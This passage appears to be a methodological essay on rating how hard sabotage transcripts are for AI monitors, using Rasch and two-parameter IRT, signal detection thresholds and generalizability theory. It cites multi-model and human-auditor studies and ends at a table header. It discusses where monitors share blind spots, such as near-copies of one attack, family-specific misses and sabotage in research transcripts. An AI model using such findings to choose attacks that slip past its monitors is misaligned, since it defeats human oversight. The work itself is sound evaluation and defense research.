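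Monitors don't all need to read the same samples. If a monitor skipped a sample, step 3 leaves that sample out of the monitor's product, and the monitor's ability is still on the common scale.

If every monitor misses a sample, step 5 has no solution, because a higher difficulty always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all their models gave the same result, since these don't help distinguish between models. Developers who do the same with attack samples should report how many samples every monitor missed, because those attacks are the most worrying.

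The assumption that abilities follow a bell curve is another weak point. It is reasonable for thousands of students, but a panel of monitors is usually a few dozen hand-picked models, often including several versions of the same one. Takayama and Shimizu avoid assuming a distribution by treating every ability as an unknown, and alternate between updating the ability estimates and the item estimates. Rasch also wanted to avoid assumptions about a population, and found a way to remove the abilities from the calculation.

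### Comparing samples without knowing the monitors' abilities

Suppose a monitor reads two samples, i and j, and catches exactly one of them. Under the Rasch model, the chance that it catches only i, divided by the chance that it catches only j, is

exp(θ − b_i) / exp(θ − b_j) = exp(b_j − b_i)

The monitor's ability cancels out. If the difficulties are 0.5 and 1.5, a weak monitor with an ability of −1 catches the easier sample but misses the harder one 16.9% of the time, and does the reverse 6.2% of the time. For a strong monitor with an ability of 2, the figures are 30.9% and 11.4%. The ratio is 2.7 in both cases, and would be the same for any other monitor.

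A tester can therefore estimate the gap in difficulty between transcripts i and j by counting the monitors that catch only one of them. If 27 monitors catch only i and 10 catch only j, the estimate is the natural logarithm of 27/10, or about 1 logit. *Measurement Essentials* (Wright and Stone, 1999) uses the same calculation to compare two people, in which case the difficulty of the questions cancels out.

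Rasch saw the importance of this only after a conversation with the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch in 1959. According to *On Specific Objectivity*, Frisch listened politely to the derivation of an earlier model until the person's ability disappeared from the formula, then kept remarking on how interesting that was. A few days later Rasch realised why it mattered and began to look for every model with this property. In 1961, Rasch made it a requirement that a comparison between two items should not depend on which people took the test or which other items were in it. Rasch later wrote that without this property, comparing two people's abilities would be like comparing the volumes of a glass and a bottle and getting an answer that depended on the heights of some books on a shelf.

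The cancellation requires the two samples to have the same discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the same ratio is

a_i(θ − b_i) − a_j(θ − b_j)

and θ drops out only if a_i equals a_j. For samples X and Y, a monitor with an ability of −1 that catches exactly one of them is 12 times as likely to have caught Y. A monitor with an ability of 2 is 7 times as likely to have caught X. Counting would then give a different answer for each panel, and even more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help. Rasch accepted that the method works only "when applicable".

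Wright and Stone take the stricter view that data that do not fit the Rasch model are not good enough to produce real measurements, so the test should be fixed rather than the model. They also argue that anyone who counts correct answers is already relying on the Rasch model, because it is the only model in which the total contains everything the answers can reveal about ability. In the two-parameter model, a catch on a sample with high discrimination counts for more in estimating a monitor's ability.

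Deleting questions with odd discriminations is reasonable for someone writing an exam, who can write replacements, but it is worse advice for testing monitors. An attack with an odd discrimination may be one that strong monitors miss for a reason nobody has thought of yet, and deleting it would make the test tidier but less useful. The two-parameter model is therefore probably the better default for monitors, even though its difficulty estimates are harder to interpret.

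Wright and Stone are less strict about how closely data must fit, asking only that the data be consistent enough for the practical purpose. They suggest checking this by repeating a comparison on different subsets. For attack samples, a tester could estimate the gap in difficulty between two samples using the stronger half of the panel, then again using the weaker half. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the measured difficulty depends partly on which monitors are in the panel.

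### A monitor that flags everything

If a test is made up only of attack samples, a monitor that flags every transcript catches every attack, so the Rasch model gives it an extremely high ability. This problem is rare in exams, where a student can rarely get every question right by always giving the same answer.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the same problem in memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes" to each when asked whether it is familiar. The score is 100%, but the participant may remember every face or none, and the experimenter can't tell which without also showing some new faces.

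A milder tendency to say "yes" also distorts difficulty estimates. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) studies people deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Cautious people answer "different" when unsure, so they do better on pairs that are different. The paper concludes that difficulty cannot be validly compared between groups with different tendencies, such as students and forensic examiners. Similarly, a panel of monitors that flag readily would make every attack sample look easy to detect.

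Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, separates the tendency to say "yes" from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. It assumes that a monitor forms an impression of how suspicious each transcript is and flags those above a threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for benign transcripts and another, further to the right, for attacks. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

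d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A second figure, the criterion c, describes the threshold:

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

A negative c means that the monitor flags readily, and a positive c means that it is cautious.

Suppose monitor J catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 40%, and monitor K catches 70% with a rate of 1%.

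| Monitor | d′ | c | Catch rate at 1% false positives | Catch rate at 40% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 1.53 | −0.51 | 21% (predicted) | 90% |
| K | 2.85 | 0.90 | 70% | 99.5% (predicted) |

K is much better than J at telling attacks from benign transcripts. But a Rasch model fitted only to the attacks would rank J higher, by about 1.35 logits if the samples are all equally difficult.

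The d′ values depend on the two bell curves having the same width, and Wixted notes that real data often break this assumption. Data from monitors may well break it, because attacks can range from blatant to nearly invisible. Suppose a monitor's impressions of attacks have twice the standard deviation of its impressions of benign transcripts, and a mean two benign standard deviations higher. The same monitor would then have a d′ of 2.16 at a false-positive rate of 1% and 1.13 at a rate of 40%. Some of the gap between J and K could therefore come from their thresholds. AUROC doesn't require equal widths, but it gives weight to false-positive rates too high for any review team to handle.

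Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because z is infinite there. A standard correction counts zero false positives as half of one, so a monitor that flags none of 50 benign transcripts gets a false-positive rate of 1%, and one that flags none of 1,000 gets 0.05%. If both catch 70% of attacks, their d′ values are 2.85 and 3.81, and the difference comes entirely from the number of benign transcripts. All monitors should therefore be tested on the same benign transcripts.

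### Equal false-positive rates, or a threshold for each monitor

One remedy is to set thresholds on benign transcripts, as before, so that all monitors have the same false-positive rate, and then fit the IRT model to data on which sabotage transcripts each one catches. The difficulties then apply directly to the conditions reviewers care about, such as a 1% false-positive rate.

This doesn't work perfectly with coarse scores. In the earlier example with 15 transcripts, lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 10%, so no threshold gave 5%. A tester could flag a random half of the transcripts that scored 7, but that adds noise. Averaging several runs of the monitor gives finer scores and is usually better. The test also needs plenty of benign transcripts, because 5% of 200 is only ten, and a few unusual ones could shift the threshold. Some monitors, including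 many human reviewers, answer only yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust.

The other remedy is to put the benign transcripts into the model and estimate a separate threshold, k, for each monitor:

attack sample: P(flag) = Φ(θ − b − k)

benign transcript: P(flag) = Φ(e − k)

Here Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. The number e measures how suspicious a particular benign transcript looks, and its average is zero. The threshold appears in both formulas, but ability appears only in the one for attacks. If transcripts of the same kind are all alike, J has a threshold of 0.25 and an ability of 1.53, while K has a threshold of 2.33 and an ability of 2.85, and these abilities are the monitors' d′ values. A monitor that flags everything gets an extremely low threshold, and its ability stays unknown.

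*Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments* (Samara, 2026) shows how to fit models of this kind with regression software. Its example is speed dating, where people guess whether each partner is interested in them. The model gives each person a sensitivity and a tendency to say "yes", and each partner a tendency to attract a "yes". In one hypothetical case, men and women are equally good at detecting interest, but men say "yes" more readily. Because only 15% of partners are interested, men are right 51.4% of the time and women 67.5%. Anyone looking only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that women are more perceptive.

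A model with thresholds can include yes-or-no reviewers and monitors that ran at different settings, but it relies more on its assumptions. For example, it predicts that J would catch 21% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, although J has never run at that rate. If the bell curves have different widths, the prediction will be wrong. Setting monitors to the same false-positive rate is therefore safer whenever they return scores. Separate thresholds make more sense for human reviewers and for old results that can't be rerun.

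### Suspicion scores

A flag discards information. At a threshold of 7, scores of 2 and 6 both count as misses, even though a monitor that gives a 6 has probably noticed something. Rasch had already extended the approach to more than two possible responses in 1961, and the version for ordered scores is now known as the polytomous Rasch model. It applies the original model to each step from one score to the next:

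log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − b − τ_k

The number τ_k describes how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine steps.

Suppose there are only three possible scores, θ − b is 0.5, the step from 1 to 2 has a τ of −1, and the step from 2 to 3 has a τ of 1. The log odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1.5, and the log odds of a 3 over a 2 are −0.5. The relative weights of the three scores are therefore 1, 4.48 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 12%, 55% and 33%.

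The estimated steps can be out of order. If monitors rarely give a 6, the step from 5 to 6 will look very hard and the step from 6 to 7 very easy. This suggests that the monitors aren't using the scale as ten increasing levels of suspicion, and merging some of the scores may help.

The polytomous model also assumes that all monitors use the scale in the same way, which they don't, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 2 and GPT-5.5's score of 7 for the same transcript showed. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by giving each judge a severity, λ:

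log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − b − λ − τ_k

In an essay exam, θ describes the student, b the question and λ the examiner who marks the answer. A severe examiner gives lower marks to everyone. The equivalent for a monitor is a tendency to give lower suspicion scores.

But a monitor is the student and the examiner at once. Attack samples can reveal only θ − λ, so a capable but reluctant monitor looks the same as a weaker one that gives high scores freely. Benign transcripts solve this too, since their formula contains e in place of θ − b:

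log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = e − λ − τ_k

A monitor's scores on benign transcripts determine its severity, and its scores on attacks then determine its ability. The model can also include a term for the prompt or for whether the monitor sees the agent's reasoning. Testers can then estimate how much each shifts the scores.

Severity captures only a consistent shift in a monitor's scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a 2026 paper on language models that mark short answers, defines a judge's leniency as its average total mark minus the correct total. A judge that wrongly accepts as many points as it wrongly rejects therefore has a leniency of zero, however many mistakes it makes. A severity term could correct for the difference if Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored every transcript lower than GPT-5.5 did, but not if it scored only unauthorised changes to live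 data lower, because those transcripts would be harder for that monitor in particular.

Some responses don't fit on a scale. Forensic examiners, for example, can call a comparison inconclusive. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* handles this by splitting each decision into a series of yes-or-no choices, with a Rasch-type model for each. A monitor might similarly refuse to answer or return text with no score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped responses that had no valid score. Dropping them is harmless if the failures are random, but if monitors refuse most often on transcripts about dangerous subjects, it could make those transcripts look easier than they are.

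### Probabilities

Some language models can also report a probability. If a monitor has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, a tester can read off the probability that it gives to each word. Takayama and Shimizu designed a model that accepts these probabilities alongside ordinary right-or-wrong results. It uses the two-parameter curve for both, and measures how badly a prediction P fits a response q by

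−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)

For a catch, q is 1 and the penalty is −log P, as in ordinary maximum likelihood. For a miss, q is 0 and the penalty is −log(1 − P). If a monitor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, q is 0.7 and the penalty is smallest when P is also 0.7.

In simulations, item estimates were considerably more precise when models reported probabilities instead of only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models that reported probabilities to 100 that gave right-or-wrong answers helped slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models. That could be valuable when few distinct monitors exist, though the simulated probabilities were less noisy by design. Adding a few right-or-wrong models to a group that all reported probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier responses equal weight.

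The method assumes that a model's probability and its rate of correct answers have the same average, but this assumption failed on real data. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with right-or-wrong answers. For the 22 models on both, the right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates. When they replaced each probability with the model's most likely answer, the average scores on the two leaderboards became much closer. A monitor could show the same gap. If it gives every attack sample a 60% chance of being sabotage, its average probability is 60%, but it catches all of them at a 50% threshold.

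Monitors that reason before answering are harder to include, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning. A tester could run such a monitor ten times and use the share of runs that flag the transcript. This reduces the noise in that monitor's result, but it adds much less to the estimate of difficulty than running ten different monitors would.

A test still needs benign transcripts when monitors report probabilities. If it contained only attacks, a monitor that gave every transcript a 90% chance of being sabotage would score very well. MMLU avoids this problem because the correct option varies between questions, so a model gains nothing by always favouring the same one.

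## Testing whether monitors share one scale of difficulty

An IRT program returns a difficulty for every attack sample, even if the monitors have no shared difficulty to measure. Suppose a test has equal numbers of attacks hidden in code and in an agent's emails. Half of the monitors catch every code attack and miss every email attack, and the other half do the reverse. Each monitor then misses half of the samples, and half of the monitors miss each sample, so a program fitting the Rasch model gives all the samples the same difficulty and all the monitors the same ability. It predicts that each monitor has a 50% chance of catching each sample, although the real chance is always 0% or 100%.

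The difficulties are meaningful only if three assumptions roughly hold:

1. One dimension: a single ability accounts for how well a monitor does on every kind of attack.
2. Local independence: given θ and b, a monitor's verdict on one sample provides no further information about its verdict on another.
3. Invariance: a sample has the same b for every group of monitors, such as models from different companies.

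### One ability or several

To test whether monitors share one scale of difficulty, testers can sort the attack samples by type, estimate each monitor's ability on each type, and correlate the estimates across types. If there is one scale, monitors that are good at catching data theft should also be good at catching sabotaged code, apart from noise. Testers can also use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that reproduce the correlations.

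A high average correlation isn't enough to show that monitors share one scale of difficulty. Suppose two panels of monitors each read four types of attack. In the first panel, monitors' abilities on any two types correlate at 0.5. In the second, types A and B correlate at 0.9, as do C and D, but all other pairs correlate at 0.3. The average is 0.5 in both panels. The table shows each panel's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation each successive factor can account for. With four types, they add up to 4.

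| Panel | First eigenvalue | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correlations 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two clusters | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first factor accounts for 62.5% of the variation in both panels, and only the later eigenvalues show that the second panel has two clusters. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise warns that the average correlation between test questions can be high even when they measure several different things.

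Parallel analysis sets a cutoff for how large an eigenvalue must be for its factor to be kept. The tester generates many random tables of the same size, in which the abilities are unrelated, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. With a very large panel, the random eigenvalues are all close to 1, so the tester would keep one factor for the first panel and two for the second. With a few dozen monitors, chance correlations spread the random eigenvalues out, and 1.3 might no longer exceed the cutoff.

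In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied these methods to their results from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The 5,255 prompts tested whether the models refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and told the truth. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each chat model eight ability estimates, and ran the factor analysis on the 134 chat models that had a valid score for every retained prompt.

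One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On a common measure of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97. Parallel analysis kept three factors, but a version based on principal components kept two. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains a difference that can make the two versions disagree: a principal component also absorbs noise specific to each benchmark, while a common factor includes only what the benchmarks share. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models directly to the individual prompts. A second dimension greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit, a third helped less than half as much, and a fourth added little. They concluded that there are at least two abilities, and used three to describe the results.

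The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. But both correlated at around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging scores on the three benchmarks would therefore cancel out much of what they have in common.

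This study tested models on prompts, not monitors on transcripts, so monitors may not have the same three factors. Its method could still be used on monitors. Its results are a reason not to assume that monitors share one scale of difficulty, since one ability explained less than half of the variance across eight tests that are all supposed to measure safety. A test of monitors could easily run into the OR-Bench-Hard problem too. If testers put benign transcripts on the same scale as attacks and count leaving them unflagged as correct, a monitor that flags readily will do well on the attacks and badly on the benign transcripts.

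One factor is sometimes enough to describe benchmark scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, which analyses economic benchmarks for AI models, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. But a large first factor doesn't rule out others. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis still supported up to three factors.

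Parallel analysis is less reliable for small panels. *Searching for G*, a paper on the dimensions of a human reasoning test, warns of problems with fewer than 500 test-takers, with highly correlated factors, and with questions that 80–90% of people answer correctly. The version based on principal components tends to find a single factor when there are several correlated ones. Finding one dimension in a panel of 30 monitors is therefore fairly weak evidence that they share one scale of difficulty.

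If there are two abilities, testers can report a separate difficulty scale for each cluster of attack types, or fit a model that includes both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives a two-ability model for AI systems under attack. Applied to monitors, it would be

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

If θ₁ is skill at reading code and θ₂ is skill at judging motives, a sample that requires only code-reading has a₂ = 0 and difficulty d/a₁ on the code-reading scale. A sample that draws on both skills has no single difficulty, because a monitor can make up for weakness in one with strength in the other.

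### Near-copies of one attack

The standard test for local independence is Yen's Q3, which can reveal attack samples that share a trick. It uses residuals, the differences between the actual results and the IRT model's predictions. If the model gives a monitor a 70% chance of catching a sample, the residual is +0.3 for a catch and −0.7 for a miss. Q3 is the correlation between two samples' residuals across all the monitors. It should be near zero if the samples have nothing in common beyond the ability the model already includes.

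There is no agreed value at which Q3 becomes a problem. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) notes that researchers use various arbitrary rules of thumb. One common threshold is 0.20, but with 40 monitors, about a fifth of independent pairs would have values above 0.20 or below −0.20 by chance.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the threshold for Q3 by simulation instead. Its data are a language model's verdicts on whether 48 answers to a prompt meet each of several criteria. The answers are the test-takers, about as many as the monitors in a large panel. The procedure simulates verdicts that satisfy independence exactly, calculates Q3 for every pair of criteria, and uses the 95th percentile of its absolute value as the threshold. When estimating each answer's quality, it leaves out the two criteria being tested, because their verdicts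 would otherwise influence the predictions they are compared with.

By design, this procedure flags 5% of pairs even when nothing is wrong. A set of 200 attack samples has 19,900 pairs, so about 995 would be flagged by chance. Testers should look for a share well above 5% and read the flagged pairs to see what they have in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that about 1% of question pairs in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, had an adjusted Q3 above 0.20, probably because the questions in each pair shared a template or topic.

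Attack sets may well do worse, because an easy way to make 100 samples is to vary one successful attack. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each of the 20 samples in a test. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of the monitor's estimated ability is about 0.45 logits. If ten of the samples are near-copies, and the monitor either catches all ten or misses all ten, the true standard error is about 1.05 logits, but the program still reports 0.45.

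In a two-parameter model, near-copies can also change what the scale measures. Monitors' verdicts on the copies are correlated, so the program gives the copies high discriminations, and θ then measures how well a monitor spots that one trick. Q3 may look normal because θ already reflects this skill. Leaving out two copies doesn't solve the problem if the other eight still determine θ. It is safer to keep only one sample from each group of copies, or to treat the group as a single item with a score from 0 to 10.

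### Differences between families of monitors

The third assumption fails when a sample is harder for one group of monitors than for another group of equal ability. Suppose a monitor from model family F and one from family G both have an ability of 1, and a sample has a difficulty of 0 for family F and 2 for family G. The monitor from F catches the sample 73% of the time, and the one from G only 27%. This is called differential item functioning (DIF). Exam boards test for it to find questions that disadvantage one group of students.

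A simple version of the test has four steps:

1. Fit the IRT model separately to each family.
2. Choose some anchors, which are samples assumed to be equally hard for both families, and use them to line up the two scales. If the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.2 for F and 0.3 for G, subtract 0.5 from every difficulty for G.
3. Compare the other samples. One with a difficulty of 1.0 for F and 2.7 for G still has a gap of 1.2 after the correction.
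4. Divide each gap by its standard error, and allow for the number of samples tested. Otherwise about 10 out of 200 samples would fail at the 5% level by chance.

With only 16 monitors in each family, the standard error of a gap is at least 0.7 logits, so even a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. The test also can't detect a change that affects every sample equally. If all the attacks are one logit harder for family G, the anchors are one logit harder too, and G just looks less able.

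Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used this kind of test on translated questions. They gave 102 language models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and fitted a separate IRT model for each language. As anchors, they used the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. A test of monitor families would instead keep the transcripts the same and change the monitors reading them.

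Difficulty rankings were fairly stable across languages, with a Kendall's W of 0.54 in the Rasch model. Kendall's W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they agree only by chance. For discrimination, it was only about 0.18 in the models that included that parameter. Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular problems. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages ranged from about 3 places for the most stable problem to about 92 for the least stable. If attack samples behave similarly, a developer could use the stable ones to compare monitors and report the others separately for each family.

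The agent that produced a transcript can also matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter treats it as a similar failure when a judge's error rate depends on which system produced the output. For example, if monitors from family F are unusually good at reading transcripts from F's own agents, a test that uses only those agents will favour F's monitors.

Another check is to split the panel in half, estimate every sample's difficulty separately with each half, and correlate the two sets of estimates. If the split is random, both halves contain monitors from every family, so a sample that is hard only for family F gets a higher difficulty in both. A high correlation then shows that the panel is large enough to average out most of the noise, but it doesn't show that the estimates would hold for a new family. Putting different families in each half is a much better test of whether the difficulty is shared.

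Splitting the monitors both at random and by family is worthwhile. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between random halves and 0.6 between halves from different families. Noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.9, so the correlation between the families' true difficulties is about 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Dhar and colleagues made a similar comparison by refitting their models on separate halves of the model pool. The estimates agreed strongly within each language, so noise probably doesn't explain the weaker agreement between languages. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same kind of split and found that discriminations can be much less stable in small cohorts.

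### How much of a score belongs to the transcript

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much of the variation in scores is shared between monitors. It divides each suspicion score into five parts:

score = mean + transcript + monitor + interaction + noise

The transcript term measures how suspicious an attack transcript looks to monitors in general, and the monitor term measures how high a monitor's scores are in general. The interaction is how far that monitor's usual score for that transcript departs from what the two terms predict, so it represents difficulty specific to that monitor. Noise is how much the score changes when the same monitor reads the same transcript again.

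Suppose the transcript term accounts for a share of 0.5 of the variance in single scores, the monitor term for 0.1, and interaction and noise together for 0.4. If n monitors each read every sample once, the reliability of the ranking based on their average scores is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4/n)

One monitor ranks the samples with a reliability of 0.56, and the mean of eight monitors ranks them with a reliability of 0.91. This calculation leaves out the monitor term of 0.1 because a monitor that scores every sample lower by the same amount does not change the ranking. If the level of the scores also matters, the monitor term counts as error, and the reliabilities fall to 0.50 and 0.89.

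These shares can't be estimated from a single monitor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a reliability coefficient of 0.52, calculated from one judge's marks, that mostly reflected the set of answers being marked. A judge that made no errors would have had the same coefficient.

To separate interaction from noise, testers need each monitor to score each transcript at least twice. If a monitor gives the same transcript a 6 and then an 8, the difference must be noise. Half the squared difference, averaged over all monitors and transcripts, estimates the noise variance. Averaging the two scores halves the noise variance but doesn't change the interaction. Suppose the noise share is 0.1, and the averaged scores have 0.35 left over after removing the transcript and monitor terms. Subtracting the halved noise, 0.05, gives an interaction share of 0.30.

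The distinction determines whether rerunning a monitor is useful. The table splits the same 0.4 in two different ways.

| Design | Interaction 0.3, noise 0.1 | Interaction 0.1, noise 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor, one run | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One monitor, eight runs | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| One monitor, unlimited runs | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Eight monitors, one run each | 0.91 | 0.91 |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a similar example using simulated ratings of English learners' writing. Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agreed closely, with a coefficient of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable. Running the same model and prompt five times raised this reliability to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

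Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected about 350,000 real judgments from nine language models, which scored chatbots' answers three times each. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning saved responses, which made the noise look like zero. Anyone rerunning a monitor should check for saved responses. Anand also found that averaging two or three judges reduced the interaction variance about as much as the formula predicts, with a median ratio of observed to predicted variance of 1.01.

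The formula assumes that the monitors are drawn independently from a population, but models from the same family often make the same mistakes. In a separate panel of five open-weight judges, Anand found 2.17 times as much disagreement between families as within them, after adjusting for how the judges used the scale. Suppose half of the 0.4 in the example is shared by all monitors in a family. Eight monitors from one family would then have a reliability of 0.69, and two from each of four families would have 0.87. In Anand's data, though, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed.

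The right reliability figure also depends on who will use the difficulties. In Kishore's example, the average of three models and four prompts had a reliability of 0.93 if the models are taken to represent any capable model, and 0.98 if they are the only ones of interest. A company that always uses the same three monitors can quote the higher figure internally. The lower figure is appropriate for published difficulty grades that others will use with their own monitors.

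Even a very reliable ranking may reflect a shared flaw. Kishore made the simulated models favour longer answers more than human raters did, and none of the reliability or agreement statistics revealed this bias. Similarly, the monitors in a panel could all tend to overlook sabotage late in a long transcript.

Pooling easy and hard types of attack can also inflate the agreement. Suppose that, of the 0.5 variance between transcripts, 0.4 comes from the difference between a blatant type of attack and a subtle one, and only 0.1 from variation within each type. The overall reliability of one monitor is still 0.56, but within either type it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.20. For the mean of eight monitors, it is 0.67 within a type instead of 0.91. The mean score therefore separates blatant attacks from subtle ones much better than it ranks the subtle attacks by difficulty.

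Similarly, in Anand's data, differences between chatbots accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores on one set of questions when the chatbots ranged from older models to the newest, but only 1.9% among ten frontier models. Developers who mostly want to compare subtle attacks should therefore calculate reliability within each attack type, and rerun the factor analysis and the split-panel check on the subtle samples alone.

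## What comparisons of monitors and human auditors show

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an IRT model of many monitors' verdicts on sabotage transcripts. The closest work in AI safety is by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose test-takers were chat models answering prompts. Outside safety, *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) is closer in design. Its test-takers are language models that mark students' short answers, and its items are the answers. Like a monitor, a marker judges someone else's work, but students don't usually write their answers to mislead the marker.

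For now, evidence on sabotage has to come from studies that ran several monitors on the same transcripts for other reasons. These studies can show whether different monitors tend to do poorly on the same transcripts, but they don't estimate a difficulty b for any transcript.

### Sixteen models scoring the same transcripts

In the largest comparison, Apollo Research ran six Claude, six Gemini and four GPT models on the same 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions with inserted failures. Each model scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10. It was told which of five types of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted or where.

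The models ranked the transcripts in similar orders. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the rank correlations were between 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Opus 4.8 had the highest correlation with the reference labels, at 0.90. Its correlation with Sonnet 5 was 0.93, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the labels. Stronger models also tended to agree more across model families.

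Some of this agreement is easy, because the transcripts range from trivial slips to catastrophes and any competent model can tell those apart. Agreement about a single transcript can be much worse. In one transcript, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design. The reference severity was 2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the transcript 1, Opus 4.8 rated it 3, GPT-5.5 rated it 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano rated it 8.

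Residuals (in this study, the reference severity minus the model's score) are more informative here because they remove the differences that the reference labels already explain. They correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When one model in such a pair underrates a transcript, the other probably does too. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern, so two monitors from the same company don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

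The correlations probably overstate how much the models' mistakes have in common, because every residual includes any error in the reference label. If two models made independent errors and the labels had errors of the same typical size, the models' residuals would still correlate at 0.5. The inflation is worst for accurate models, whose own errors are small, and the Claude and GPT pairs with high correlations include some of the most accurate models in the test. Comparing each model's score with the average of the other families' scores would be a useful check, since it wouldn't depend on the labels.

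Averaging different models' scores is a second way to look for family-specific errors. If two models' errors correlate at 0.78, averaging their scores removes only 11% of the error variance, compared with half if the errors were independent. Apollo Research found that averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times. The best single model had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the labels, the best pair (GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8) had 0.91, and the best three (those two and Gemini 3.1 Pro) had 0.92. The average error of the best choice fell from 0.90 points for one model to 0.85 for two and 0.82 for three.

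These gains are small, and they are upper limits because Apollo Research picked the best combinations using the same data on which it scored them. All the winning combinations mixed families, but 84 of the 120 possible pairs do too, so a mixed pair would often win by luck. The best trio on each measure had one model from each company, which is slightly stronger evidence because only about a quarter of possible trios do. Together with the residuals, this makes it likely that part of the errors is family-specific, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

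There is also some evidence that the same failure types are easy or hard for different models. Nearly every model scored unauthorised deletions more accurately than the other types, and most models had trouble with the same type. Rank correlation can make a type look hard just because its transcripts are about equally severe, but deletions also had lower average errors.

These results are only indirect evidence about detection, because a low score can mean that a monitor missed a problem or that it detected the problem but rated it unimportant, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the changes to live data. Apollo Research reported no catch rates or false-positive rates, and said it would publish results for yes-or-no detection later.

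Models can agree closely without using the severity scale properly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted Rasch models to language models' ratings of text on several scales, including insult and violence. On the violence scale, the models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the steps between the scores were in no consistent order. How severely a model rated text also correlated with its general capability (0.52). If monitors behave the same way, replacing a panel's old models with newer ones could shift the scores on every transcript, even if the transcripts are no easier to catch.

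### People and AI models auditing the same research

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) measured detection directly. One human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, ran ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated nine of them, three of them twice, aiming for a wrong conclusion. The resulting 12 sabotaged transcripts, alongside 10 benign ones, contained 33 separate flaws, or mechanisms. Each of the 17 major ones had to be corrected to reach the right conclusion, while the 16 minor ones did less damage.

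Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each, with three to six people reading each transcript. They had better tools than monitors usually do, including AI assistants, audits written by Claude Opus 4.8, and the ability to run experiments. After each audit, they gave a probability that the transcript contained sabotage and five guesses about what was wrong. Nine AI models also audited every transcript twice, using two different prompts, but couldn't run experiments.

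| Auditor | AUROC | Mechanisms fully identified | Score with half credit for partial identification |
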